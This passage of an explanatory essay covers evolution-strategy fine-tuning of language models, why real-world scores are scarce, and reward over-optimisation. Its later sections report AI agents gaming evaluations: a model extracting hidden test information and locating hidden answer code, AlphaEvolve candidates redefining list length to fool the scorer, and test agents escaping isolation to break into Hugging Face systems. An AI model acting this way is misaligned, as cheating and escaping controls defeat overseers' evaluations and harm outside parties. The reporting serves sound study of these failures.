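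The likely answer is that most of the error does no harm. Moving the weights in a useless direction costs nothing if the score doesn't depend on that direction. What matters is the curvature of the score, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the score is quadratic and the gradient points in the direction of sharpest curvature. Add up the curvatures in all d directions, divide by the sharpest one, and call the result D. With the best choice of step size, an ES step then gains on average

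1 / (1 + (D + 1)/N)

times as much as the best step along the exact gradient. If a billion directions are all equally curved, D is a billion, and 30 perturbations achieve about three hundred-millionths of the gain. If the second direction is half as curved as the first, the third a third as curved, and so on, D is only about 21 for the same billion weights. Thirty perturbations then achieve 57 per cent.

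Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) build their theory on this idea in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*. They define an *effective dimension*, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute values of all the curvatures, taken at the point where that sum is largest. For convex quadratic functions, they prove that the number of evaluations depends on this quantity instead of on d times the sharpest curvature. They cite measurements on a three-layer handwritten-digit classifier in which a few directions are sharply curved and the rest are nearly flat. Their guarantee for general non-convex functions is weaker because it keeps a term proportional to d. Language model scores are in this general class, so the theory makes the Countdown results less surprising but doesn't predict them.

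Qiu and colleagues offer a related explanation, also tentatively. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a language model has a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that the weights need to move in only a few directions. When they measured the sizes of the changes that ES made to the weights on Countdown, they found them almost indistinguishable from those of a random walk. This is what one would expect if nearly all of each update was noise in directions that didn't affect the score, and a small remainder improved it.

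Noise that is harmless on Countdown may still damage other abilities. There is little evidence about such forgetting. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, models trained with ES stayed closer to the original model's predictions than GRPO models with similar scores, but the test used only two questions for training and eight for testing.

Starting from a pretrained model also matters. *Neural Thickets* showed that random changes near a large pretrained model often improve it, so a sample of 30 will usually contain some good ones. The model can have learned only a little from the scores themselves. Even at 16 bits each, the 15,000 scores held at most 30 kilobytes of information, while the weights of a 7-billion-weight model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The tuned model's knowledge of arithmetic and English therefore came almost entirely from pretraining.

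### Making large populations affordable

Thirty perturbations are few partly because more would be slow. Each perturbed model needs its own noise for every weight, and a graphics processor then spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Sarkar and colleagues call their remedy EGGROLL. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, it builds the noise by multiplying two thin matrices,

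E = ABᵀ/√r,

where A is m by r and B is n by r, often with r = 1. Full noise for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 16.8 million random numbers, and rank-one noise takes 8,192. The perturbed layer turns an input u into Wu + (σ/√r)A(Bᵀu). All the perturbed models share the weights W, so the processor can calculate that part for many of them in one large, efficient multiplication. With large populations and a billion weights, training ran about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and reached up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model.

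Such crude noise can still explore well because the update adds up many perturbations. Each one can reach only a tiny part of the space of matrices, but their sum can be any matrix. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that rank-one noise increases the squared error by only 0.098 per cent for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. They also show that EGGROLL's average update need not be the gradient of any function, and they construct a case in which it pushes the weights away from an optimum. This flaw disappears when the score is quadratic over the range of the perturbations, and it shrinks as σ²/r decreases.

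Sarkar and colleagues' results on Countdown partly confirm Qiu and colleagues'. With EGGROLL, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model to 35 per cent accuracy, against 23 per cent for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL unusually well because its memory stays a fixed size, whereas a transformer's grows with the text, so many more perturbed copies fit on one processor. On Qwen transformers, the kind of model for which Qiu and colleagues had reported large advantages, ES did about as well as GRPO.

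They also trained an RWKV-7 model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024, from 7 to 33 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 11 to 13 per cent on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so the gain on AIME 2024 is about five more correct answers. They could not compare these results with GRPO, which needed more memory than they had.

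Kaya and Hashemi's own method, LOO-ROLL, gets more out of each evaluation. EGGROLL runs every perturbation with both signs so that anything the two runs have in common, such as a hard set of questions, cancels out. LOO-ROLL runs it once and subtracts the average score of all the other perturbed models, which cancels the common part just as well. The same number of evaluations then covers twice as many perturbations and halves the squared error. (Qiu and colleagues' third step, subtracting the population's average, does the same thing apart from a constant factor.)

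LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons at equal running time, on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. Nine of the differences were still significant after a correction for running many tests. On the 14-billion-weight model, LOO-ROLL scored 7.9 percentage points higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K and 8.1 points higher on MATH-500. Both methods are forms of ES, so the results show how much room ES had to improve, but not how it compares with reinforcement learning at that size.

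### Starting from nothing

All these models learned language from gradients before they were trained with ES. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model entirely with ES, starting from random weights. The network has six layers of width 256, stores its weights as 8-bit integers and predicts text one character at a time. They scored it by log loss and varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576, always with 16 sequences of text per step. Larger populations did better. The best model reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained with gradients.

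That comparison is much less favourable to ES than it looks. The gradient-trained network had the same number of layers, width and amount of data per step as the ES network, but it was a transformer with 32-bit numbers, whereas the ES network was recurrent, so the training method was not the only difference. The researchers trained the transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers normally use methods such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and usually does much better. The largest ES run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With that much extra computation, a gradient method could have trained a bigger network on far more text.

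Both networks are also poor language models. The best language models get below 1 bit per byte, although on other texts. The experiment does show that score-only search can train a language model from scratch, including one built from integers and without the smooth functions that gradients require. Sarkar and colleagues present the method as a way to use computation when data are scarce.

The ES network's small size helps explain why the training succeeded. A transformer with six layers of width 256 has roughly 5 million weights. If the ES network has about as many, trying half a million perturbations with both signs gives a gradient estimate with a cosine of about 0.3 to the true gradient. Keeping the same cosine for a billion weights would take over 200 million evaluations per step.

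The record for images is no larger. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley used ES to train a convolutional network, long the standard type for images, with about 3 million weights. ES came close to the performance of stochastic gradient descent once the population was large enough.

Larger networks might need far fewer perturbations, even when training starts from random weights, if their effective dimension is low, meaning that only a few directions matter at each stage of training. But the measurements that suggest this come from small networks and from fine-tuning, and a network learning a language from scratch presumably has to move in many more directions over the course of training than one learning a puzzle. Even with a low effective dimension at each step, the information bound would still apply, because everything the network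 learns has to come through its scores.

Fine-tuning has another advantage over training from scratch. A pretrained model already solves some Countdown puzzles, so some perturbed copies solve more than others. Copies of a randomly initialized network all produce gibberish and score zero, so ES has no differences to learn from. Log loss avoids this problem because any change in the predictions changes the score. But log loss is differentiable, and for an ordinary network, computing its exact gradient takes about as much compute as a few evaluations, so a developer has little reason to estimate the gradient from millions of them.

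## Why scores from the real world are scarce

Evolution strategies improved language models on Countdown puzzles using about three million computer-graded answers per model (500 steps, 30 perturbed copies per step and 200 questions per copy). A computer that grades a thousand answers a second would grade them all in 50 minutes. If each answer had instead required a one-day trial in the world, such as a shift worked by a delivery robot, running the trials in sequence would have taken about 8,200 years.

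*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues simulated eight of these obstacles and tested two leading algorithms on them. Both algorithms failed quickly when mild versions of several obstacles were combined. Most of the obstacles affect any search that gets its scores from the real world.

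### Time and money

In the 2020 experiments, each algorithm got 30,000 attempts at each of four tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid walk, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. Testing the algorithms without any added difficulty therefore took 1.2 million attempts. A real robot that needed a minute per attempt, including getting back on its feet, would have to run for 2.3 years without a break, and would probably wear out before it finished. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions, and real interactions take time and damage hardware.

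Many real trials take much longer than a minute. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors give examples in which a single time step lasts from an hour to several months.

Each trial also uses materials, staff and equipment. If one trial costs $1,000, a million trials cost $1 billion, whether they happen one after another or all at once.

### Noise and drift

Suppose a robot picks up an object in 50 per cent of attempts, and a new candidate would succeed in 55 per cent. After n attempts with each, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For the five-point difference to be twice the standard error, n has to be 800, so comparing the two takes 1,600 attempts. By the same criterion, a one-point difference takes 40,000. A million attempts is therefore enough for 625 comparisons with a five-point difference, or 25 with a one-point difference.

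Qiu and colleagues could remove this noise from Countdown, but a robot's surroundings will always have some. Independent errors of this kind are also why, in the worst case, the number of scores that score-only search needs grows with the square of the number of weights.

Repeating a trial averages out random errors but not steady changes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention worn joints and deposits in pipes, which sensors often miss. If a pump becomes less efficient during the search, later candidates score worse than equally good earlier ones. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, identify change and the shortage of live interactions as the two main obstacles. Their example is a phone app that learns when to send people health advice. People differ, and technology and habits change within a few years, so a score from an earlier version of the app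 may no longer apply.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The effects of a medical treatment may take months to appear. A search that uses each round of results to choose the next candidates has to wait for those effects at every step. If outcomes took a year, the 500 steps of the Countdown run would take 500 years, no matter how many patients took part in each step. Other events would also affect the patients during that year, making the scores noisier.

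Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put a price in computation on slow feedback. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world.) She estimated the computation needed to train such a system as

F × H × KP^α,

where F is the computation per second of the system's experience and H is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. The last factor is the number of pieces needed by a network with P weights, with K and α estimated from earlier research. Her median estimate was about 10^31 arithmetic operations for horizons of around half a minute and about 10^38 for horizons of around a year. In the second case she expected the system to run at thousands of steps a second, because otherwise training would take too long. A simulated world can run that fast, but a real one can't.

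### Trials that nobody can undo

Trials are harder to reset in the real world than in simulation. One command returns a simulated robot to its starting position, but when a real robot breaks plates in a kitchen, someone has to pick them up. A patient who has taken one drug is no longer untreated when the next is tried. Gazi and colleagues note that people who find a health app annoying may remove it, which permanently ends the trial for them.

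Bad candidates can also do harm. Developers have to run a candidate to find out that it is bad, and methods such as evolution strategies generate candidates by making random changes. If one trial in 10,000 injures somebody, a million trials will injure about a hundred people. Developers can restrict the search to cautious changes, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the resulting data then cover very few of the situations the system might encounter. If the data include no near-accidents, the system has little evidence about how to avoid accidents.

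### How far parallel trials help

Each step of the Countdown run uses 6,000 trials. With 6,000 delivery robots working at once, each step would take a day, and the run would take 500 days instead of 8,200 years. More robots would shorten it further only if the extra scores let the search take fewer steps, and this benefit shrinks as robots are added. In the earlier example of a billion unequally curved directions, a step using 30 perturbations gains 57 per cent as much as a step using the exact gradient. With 300 perturbations it gains 93 per cent, and with 3,000 it gains 99 per cent, so extra robots after that would add almost nothing.

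Random guessing has no such limit, since no guess depends on earlier scores, but it needs far too many guesses.

Running trials in parallel also requires several copies of the system being tested. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that often only one exists, as with a particular data centre. Even when there are several, they may differ. For example, one robot's motors may be more worn than another's, so testing candidates on different robots adds noise to the comparison. An experiment they cite used four real robots to learn to open doors, whereas a training program can start thousands of identical simulations.

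### AlphaEvolve and scorers that run on a computer

These obstacles largely disappear when the thing to improve is itself a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that searches over code. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

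1. Draw a promising program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt for a language model, with their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. Apply the edit that the model proposes.
4. Run the new program, score it and add it to the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this kind of search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Random changes to code usually break it, so a model that has learned to program proposes much better candidates. FunSearch, an earlier system with smaller models, used millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. That makes it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on one evaluation. Ten thousand such evaluations take a million compute-hours, or six weeks on a thousand machines. Users can save more compute by giving each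 program easy tests first and running the demanding ones only if it passes.

One of the problems was to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. Each candidate was a program that searched for a multiplication method. AlphaEvolve scored it by the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number from random starts. One candidate found a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that works for complex numbers and can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, takes 49. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

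It also sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent on average, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. The scorer timed each candidate on real chips, so the scores came from the real world. But the tests were short, cheap and harmless, and Google had plenty of chips.

Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require experiments by hand. A good scorer can take a lot of work to build even when it runs on a computer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

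### Laboratories that run their own experiments

Robots can do some of the manual work. In a *self-driving laboratory*, a program chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the program uses the measurements to choose the next one. Usually, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes, the program assigns a probability to each hypothesis, picks an experiment that should be informative, and updates the probabilities when the result arrives. This can take far fewer trials than a score-only search, because a measurement of a material's structure contains much more information than a single score. CAMEO, a system described in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), looks for new inorganic materials this way.

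The approach has spread beyond chemistry. *JARVIS* (2026) presents an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards on its own. But even automated experiments are slower than calculations. A laboratory that completed a hundred experiments a day would take about 27 years to complete a million.

Automation doesn't guarantee a correct score either. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that an autonomous laboratory had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. The journal published a correction in 2026, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that the work no longer counts as a settled discovery of 43 new materials. The robots had made something in each case, but identifying it and determining whether it was new required a more careful analysis of its structure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such laboratories can use their results to choose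 further experiments within one apparatus, but can't work unattended as general scientists.

### Simulators, world models and human raters

A simulator replaces trials with calculations. It saves time and money, can run as thousands of copies, and does no harm when a candidate fails. Simulation worked well when Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator based on records of past workloads, and engineers tested the winner on more recent records before using it everywhere. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, matching the simulator's result. The main quantities in this problem are processor time and memory, which Google already measures. The rule only ranks machines that another program has found suitable, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't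 give a job to a machine that is unable to run it.

Simulating the cooling of the same buildings is much harder. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-centre cooling and the handling of soft objects as systems too complex to model properly. A simulator's errors are also worse than noise in one respect, because more runs don't average them out. If it underestimates friction by 10 per cent, a million runs will give a precise score for the wrong amount of friction. Developers often vary friction and other settings at random, so that the AI system has to cope with a range of conditions. This helps if the range includes the real conditions, though a system that has to handle every setting may do worse in any particular one.

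Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation. The game is realistic, but the contest also took place in the game, so the agent's win is weak evidence that it could drive a real car.

Where nobody can write a simulator, a network can learn one from recorded interactions. Such a *world model* predicts what will happen after each action, so the search can try out candidates inside it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce the number of real trials. But the model's errors build up, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and no recovery, the model has only a 37 per cent chance of still being right after 100 steps. It is also least reliable where it has few records to learn from. If it wrongly predicts high scores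 there, the search tends to end up in those areas, which is a form of over-optimisation.

Human ratings avoid the wait for real-world outcomes. For customer service, Cotra suggests training a reward model on people's ratings of call transcripts. At five minutes per rating, a million ratings take about 83,000 hours, which a thousand people could finish in two working weeks. A rating of a short call may be close to what the company wants to know. But a doctor's rating of a treatment plan measures whether the plan looks sensible, which may not predict the patient's health a year later.

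### What evolution spent

Biological evolution is the only real-world search known to have produced sight and speech. The candidates are genomes, each evaluation is an organism's life, and the score is roughly how many of its offspring survive. These evaluations were slow and noisy, and many organisms died before reproducing. Even with enormous numbers of organisms living at the same time, the search took hundreds of millions of years.

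In 2020, Cotra used the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history as one of several reference points for how much computation it would take to train transformative AI.

| Reference point | Median estimate (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
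| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 |

If the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, 10^41 operations since then is an average of about 5 × 10^24 per second. That is about as much computation as five billion human brains perform, using Cotra's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for each brain.

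Critics objected that this counts the animals' neurons but leaves out their surroundings. Anyone repeating the search on a computer would also have to simulate the weather, food and predators that nature supplied, which might take much more computation than simulating the neurons. Others replied that a simple environment might be enough if the simulated animals spent long enough in it. Another objection is that this overestimates the computation needed, because evolution selected for reproduction and produced language only incidentally, while engineers can select for language directly.

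Events since 2020 support those who thought the estimate too high, at least for sight and language. A network that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 32 trillion tokens needs about 2 × 10^25 operations, at the usual six per weight per token. That is less than a millionth of a billionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Cotra relied mainly on the neural network estimates and never claimed that AI would need to repeat evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that much of her framework has held up, but that her forecast of AI matching human abilities around the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

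### Learning from records first

Those networks needed so little because developers trained them on records instead of trials. A labelled photograph or a page of text describes something that has already happened, and someone else has already done the work, so training on it requires no new events in the world. Developers could therefore build systems that see and use language despite the scarcity of real-world scores, although that scarcity rules out building them from such scores alone.

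The same approach can reduce the number of trials for systems that act in the world. Robot developers often have logs from human operators or simpler control programs, and hospitals have patient records. Developers can train a system on this data, try it in the world, add the new data and train again. Text from the web may also help. RT-2, a 2023 project that *JARVIS* cites, transferred knowledge from the web to robot control.

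In principle, earlier training could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If it narrows the possibilities to 1,000 equally likely policies (rules for choosing actions), and each trial rules out half of those that remain, ten trials are enough to find the right one. Noise would make it necessary to repeat each trial, but even 1,600 attempts per trial would total only 16,000, which would take about 11 days at one attempt a minute.

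Developers can use old records to score a new policy only if the records contain the relevant evidence. Suppose an old controller chose between two actions at random, 20 times per episode, and developers want to score a policy that always takes the first action. Only about one logged episode in a million follows that policy from start to finish. Logs also contain few accidents, because operators avoid them. Gazi and colleagues warn that the people in earlier data may differ from those the system will serve next.

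Knowledge from text doesn't always carry over into practice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites a 2025 study in which good answers to questions about a scientific field did not reliably indicate competence in the laboratory. No archive contains the effects of a drug that nobody has made. A model trained on all of the medical literature may suggest better drugs to try, but testing whether one helps patients after a year still takes a year.

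## When a higher score stops meaning a better system

A developer who can't wait for patients' results may use doctors' ratings of treatment plans as the score. The search will find plans that doctors rate highly, and some of these will also be better for patients. But as the search goes on, a high rating becomes weaker evidence that a plan works. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

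A candidate's *value* is how well it achieves the intended goal. If value and score are on the same scale, the gap between them is the score minus the value. A search can widen this gap by favouring candidates that the scorer happens to overrate, finding behaviour that a flawed test wrongly rewards, or finding candidates that influence the scorer itself.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose each candidate's score is its value plus an error, and both come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates by value would give a winner with an average value of about 3.2. Picking by score gives a winner with an average score of about 4.6, because scores are √2 times as spread out as values. Value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that score on average. The winner's value therefore averages about 2.3,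 which is still far above the average candidate's.

Gao and colleagues give the general rule for bell curves with mean 0. A candidate with score s has an average value of

s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If errors are three times as spread out as values, only a tenth of the winner's score is value, and the best of 1,000 candidates has a value of about 1.0. More search still raises the value in this case, though more slowly than it raises the score.

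That depends on the shape of the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t² for every t above 1. Half of all errors are below 1.5, but one in a thousand is above 31 and one in a million is above 1,000. A candidate's value hardly ever exceeds 5, so in a large search the candidate with the largest error nearly always wins. The table gives the winner's average value, compared with an average of 0 for a randomly chosen candidate.

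| Number of candidates | Chosen by value | Chosen by score, bell-curve error | Chosen by score, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, taking the better of two candidates gives a better result than taking the best of a million. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens whenever the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value does. As the score needed to win rises, the winner's average value falls to that of a random candidate. If the error's tail is thin enough and values have no upper limit, the winner's average value instead grows without limit.

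Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, to find out which case applies. They scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model and 30,000 strings of random tokens. The score distributions were mostly close to a bell curve, although one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because they could measure only the total score, not the error. They also doubt that error and value are independent in practice. And a sample of 30,000 can't reveal much about errors that occur once in a million answers, which a long search might find.

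### How the loss grows with more search

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score as the true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then searched for answers that scored highly on a small reward model, either by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

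The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the value rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system and the starting model, measured in nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The gain in value was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

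where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the search method. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best result comes at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and drawing more answers makes the chosen one worse. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

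Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more search. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Searching with a larger language model, with 6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion, left the peak in almost the same place.

Bell-curve errors never make the value fall, so they can't explain these results. Gao and colleagues think the value falls mainly because search moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the search then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They saw this happen in other experiments.

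Some newer training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's preferences, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for value, although a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists flattery and made-up mathematics among the other shortcuts that such training can encourage.

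Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the values of possible answers come independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

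σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the limit on data is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the system can't do better than picking the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of n draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean on average, which grows very slowly. With p = 1, doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion.

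Real reward models can generalise from one answer to similar ones, but this model rules that out by making the values independent. The formula's shape still fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gains. Both teams measured the gap to a large reward model, so their results leave out any further gap between that model and what people want.

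### Flaws in the test

A scorer can also be badly wrong on inputs that nobody has checked. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images to get high confidence from an image classifier. The results were static and abstract patterns that people couldn't recognise, but the classifier labelled some of them as particular objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. It was good at labelling ordinary photographs, but the search wasn't limited to images like those.

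Kwa and colleagues ran a similar search on a reward model, looking for strings of tokens with high scores. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary answers. The string was meaningless and the gain was modest, though a stronger search might find a string that scores higher.

Software tests have flaws too, although they look more objective. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, a system reads the description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per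 cent of the 138.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't give. In one problem, a correct fix fails unless it uses the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. For example, one problem's tests cover three faults, but its description covers only one.

The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A system that wrote correct code without access to the hidden details would therefore score about 84 per cent, and the best published score had reached 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, the easiest way to gain more points is to have trained on the hidden details. All three models that OpenAI tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, so their training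 data must have included these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning reproduced a detail from the project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the others.

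Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the most common complaint from human reviewers for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Reinforcement learning on tests like these would reward incomplete fixes and copied answers, and penalise correct code that used the wrong names.

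Copying and similar tricks can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code containing the expected answer.

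METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remains for the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may also underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

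### When the system can reach its scorer

A candidate program can't change a scorer that is only a mathematical function, but it may be able to interfere with one that runs as a program on a computer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports an example from a user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The user said AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Any measurement of the list's length then depended on the candidate's own definition.

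When a system can influence its scorer in this way, its score can lose all connection to its value. An overrated answer usually still has to look like a good one, but a program that can set its own score needs no other ability to score well. An exhaustive search would certainly find such a program if the search space contained one and the program could reach the scorer. Gao and colleagues expected no such manipulation in their experiments because their models were too weak, and they warn that their formulas may fail for more capable systems.

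Current AI systems are capable enough to try to pass tests in ways their developers didn't intend. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. It also reports that the agents' efforts didn't improve their scores, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make. Both accounts describe agents going far outside their assigned tasks to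 get a passing grade.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

One common remedy is to penalise the system during reinforcement learning for moving away from the model it started as. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a multiple of the KL divergence between the two. They expect the reward model to be most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so a system that stays close to those answers should have less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

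Gao and colleagues tested penalties of various sizes and found that the value depended only on how far the system had moved, with or without a penalty. A penalty had the same effect on the value as stopping the training earlier. At a given distance, it raised the small reward model's score but not the value. They caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

If errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. In the earlier example, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t², an error of more than a million occurs once in 10^12 answers. Suppose a system learns to produce such an answer once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015 nats, compared with about 5.9 nats for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. The penalty is therefore tiny,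 although the system's value is practically the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, for any heavy-tailed score, some system reaches the target average within the allowed divergence, however high the target and however small the divergence. They don't claim that training would necessarily find such a system. Limiting the scores prevents the problem. If no answer could score more than 10, one strange answer in 100,000 would add at most 0.0001 to the average. They also prove that a penalty leads to good results when errors are light-tailed and independent of the value. But since real errors probably aren't independent, they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training against imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

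### Stopping early, combining scorers and revising them

Stopping early works only if developers know when to stop. They can't tell from the score, because it keeps rising after the value has peaked. They need a measure of value that the search doesn't use, such as fresh human judgements of a sample of answers.

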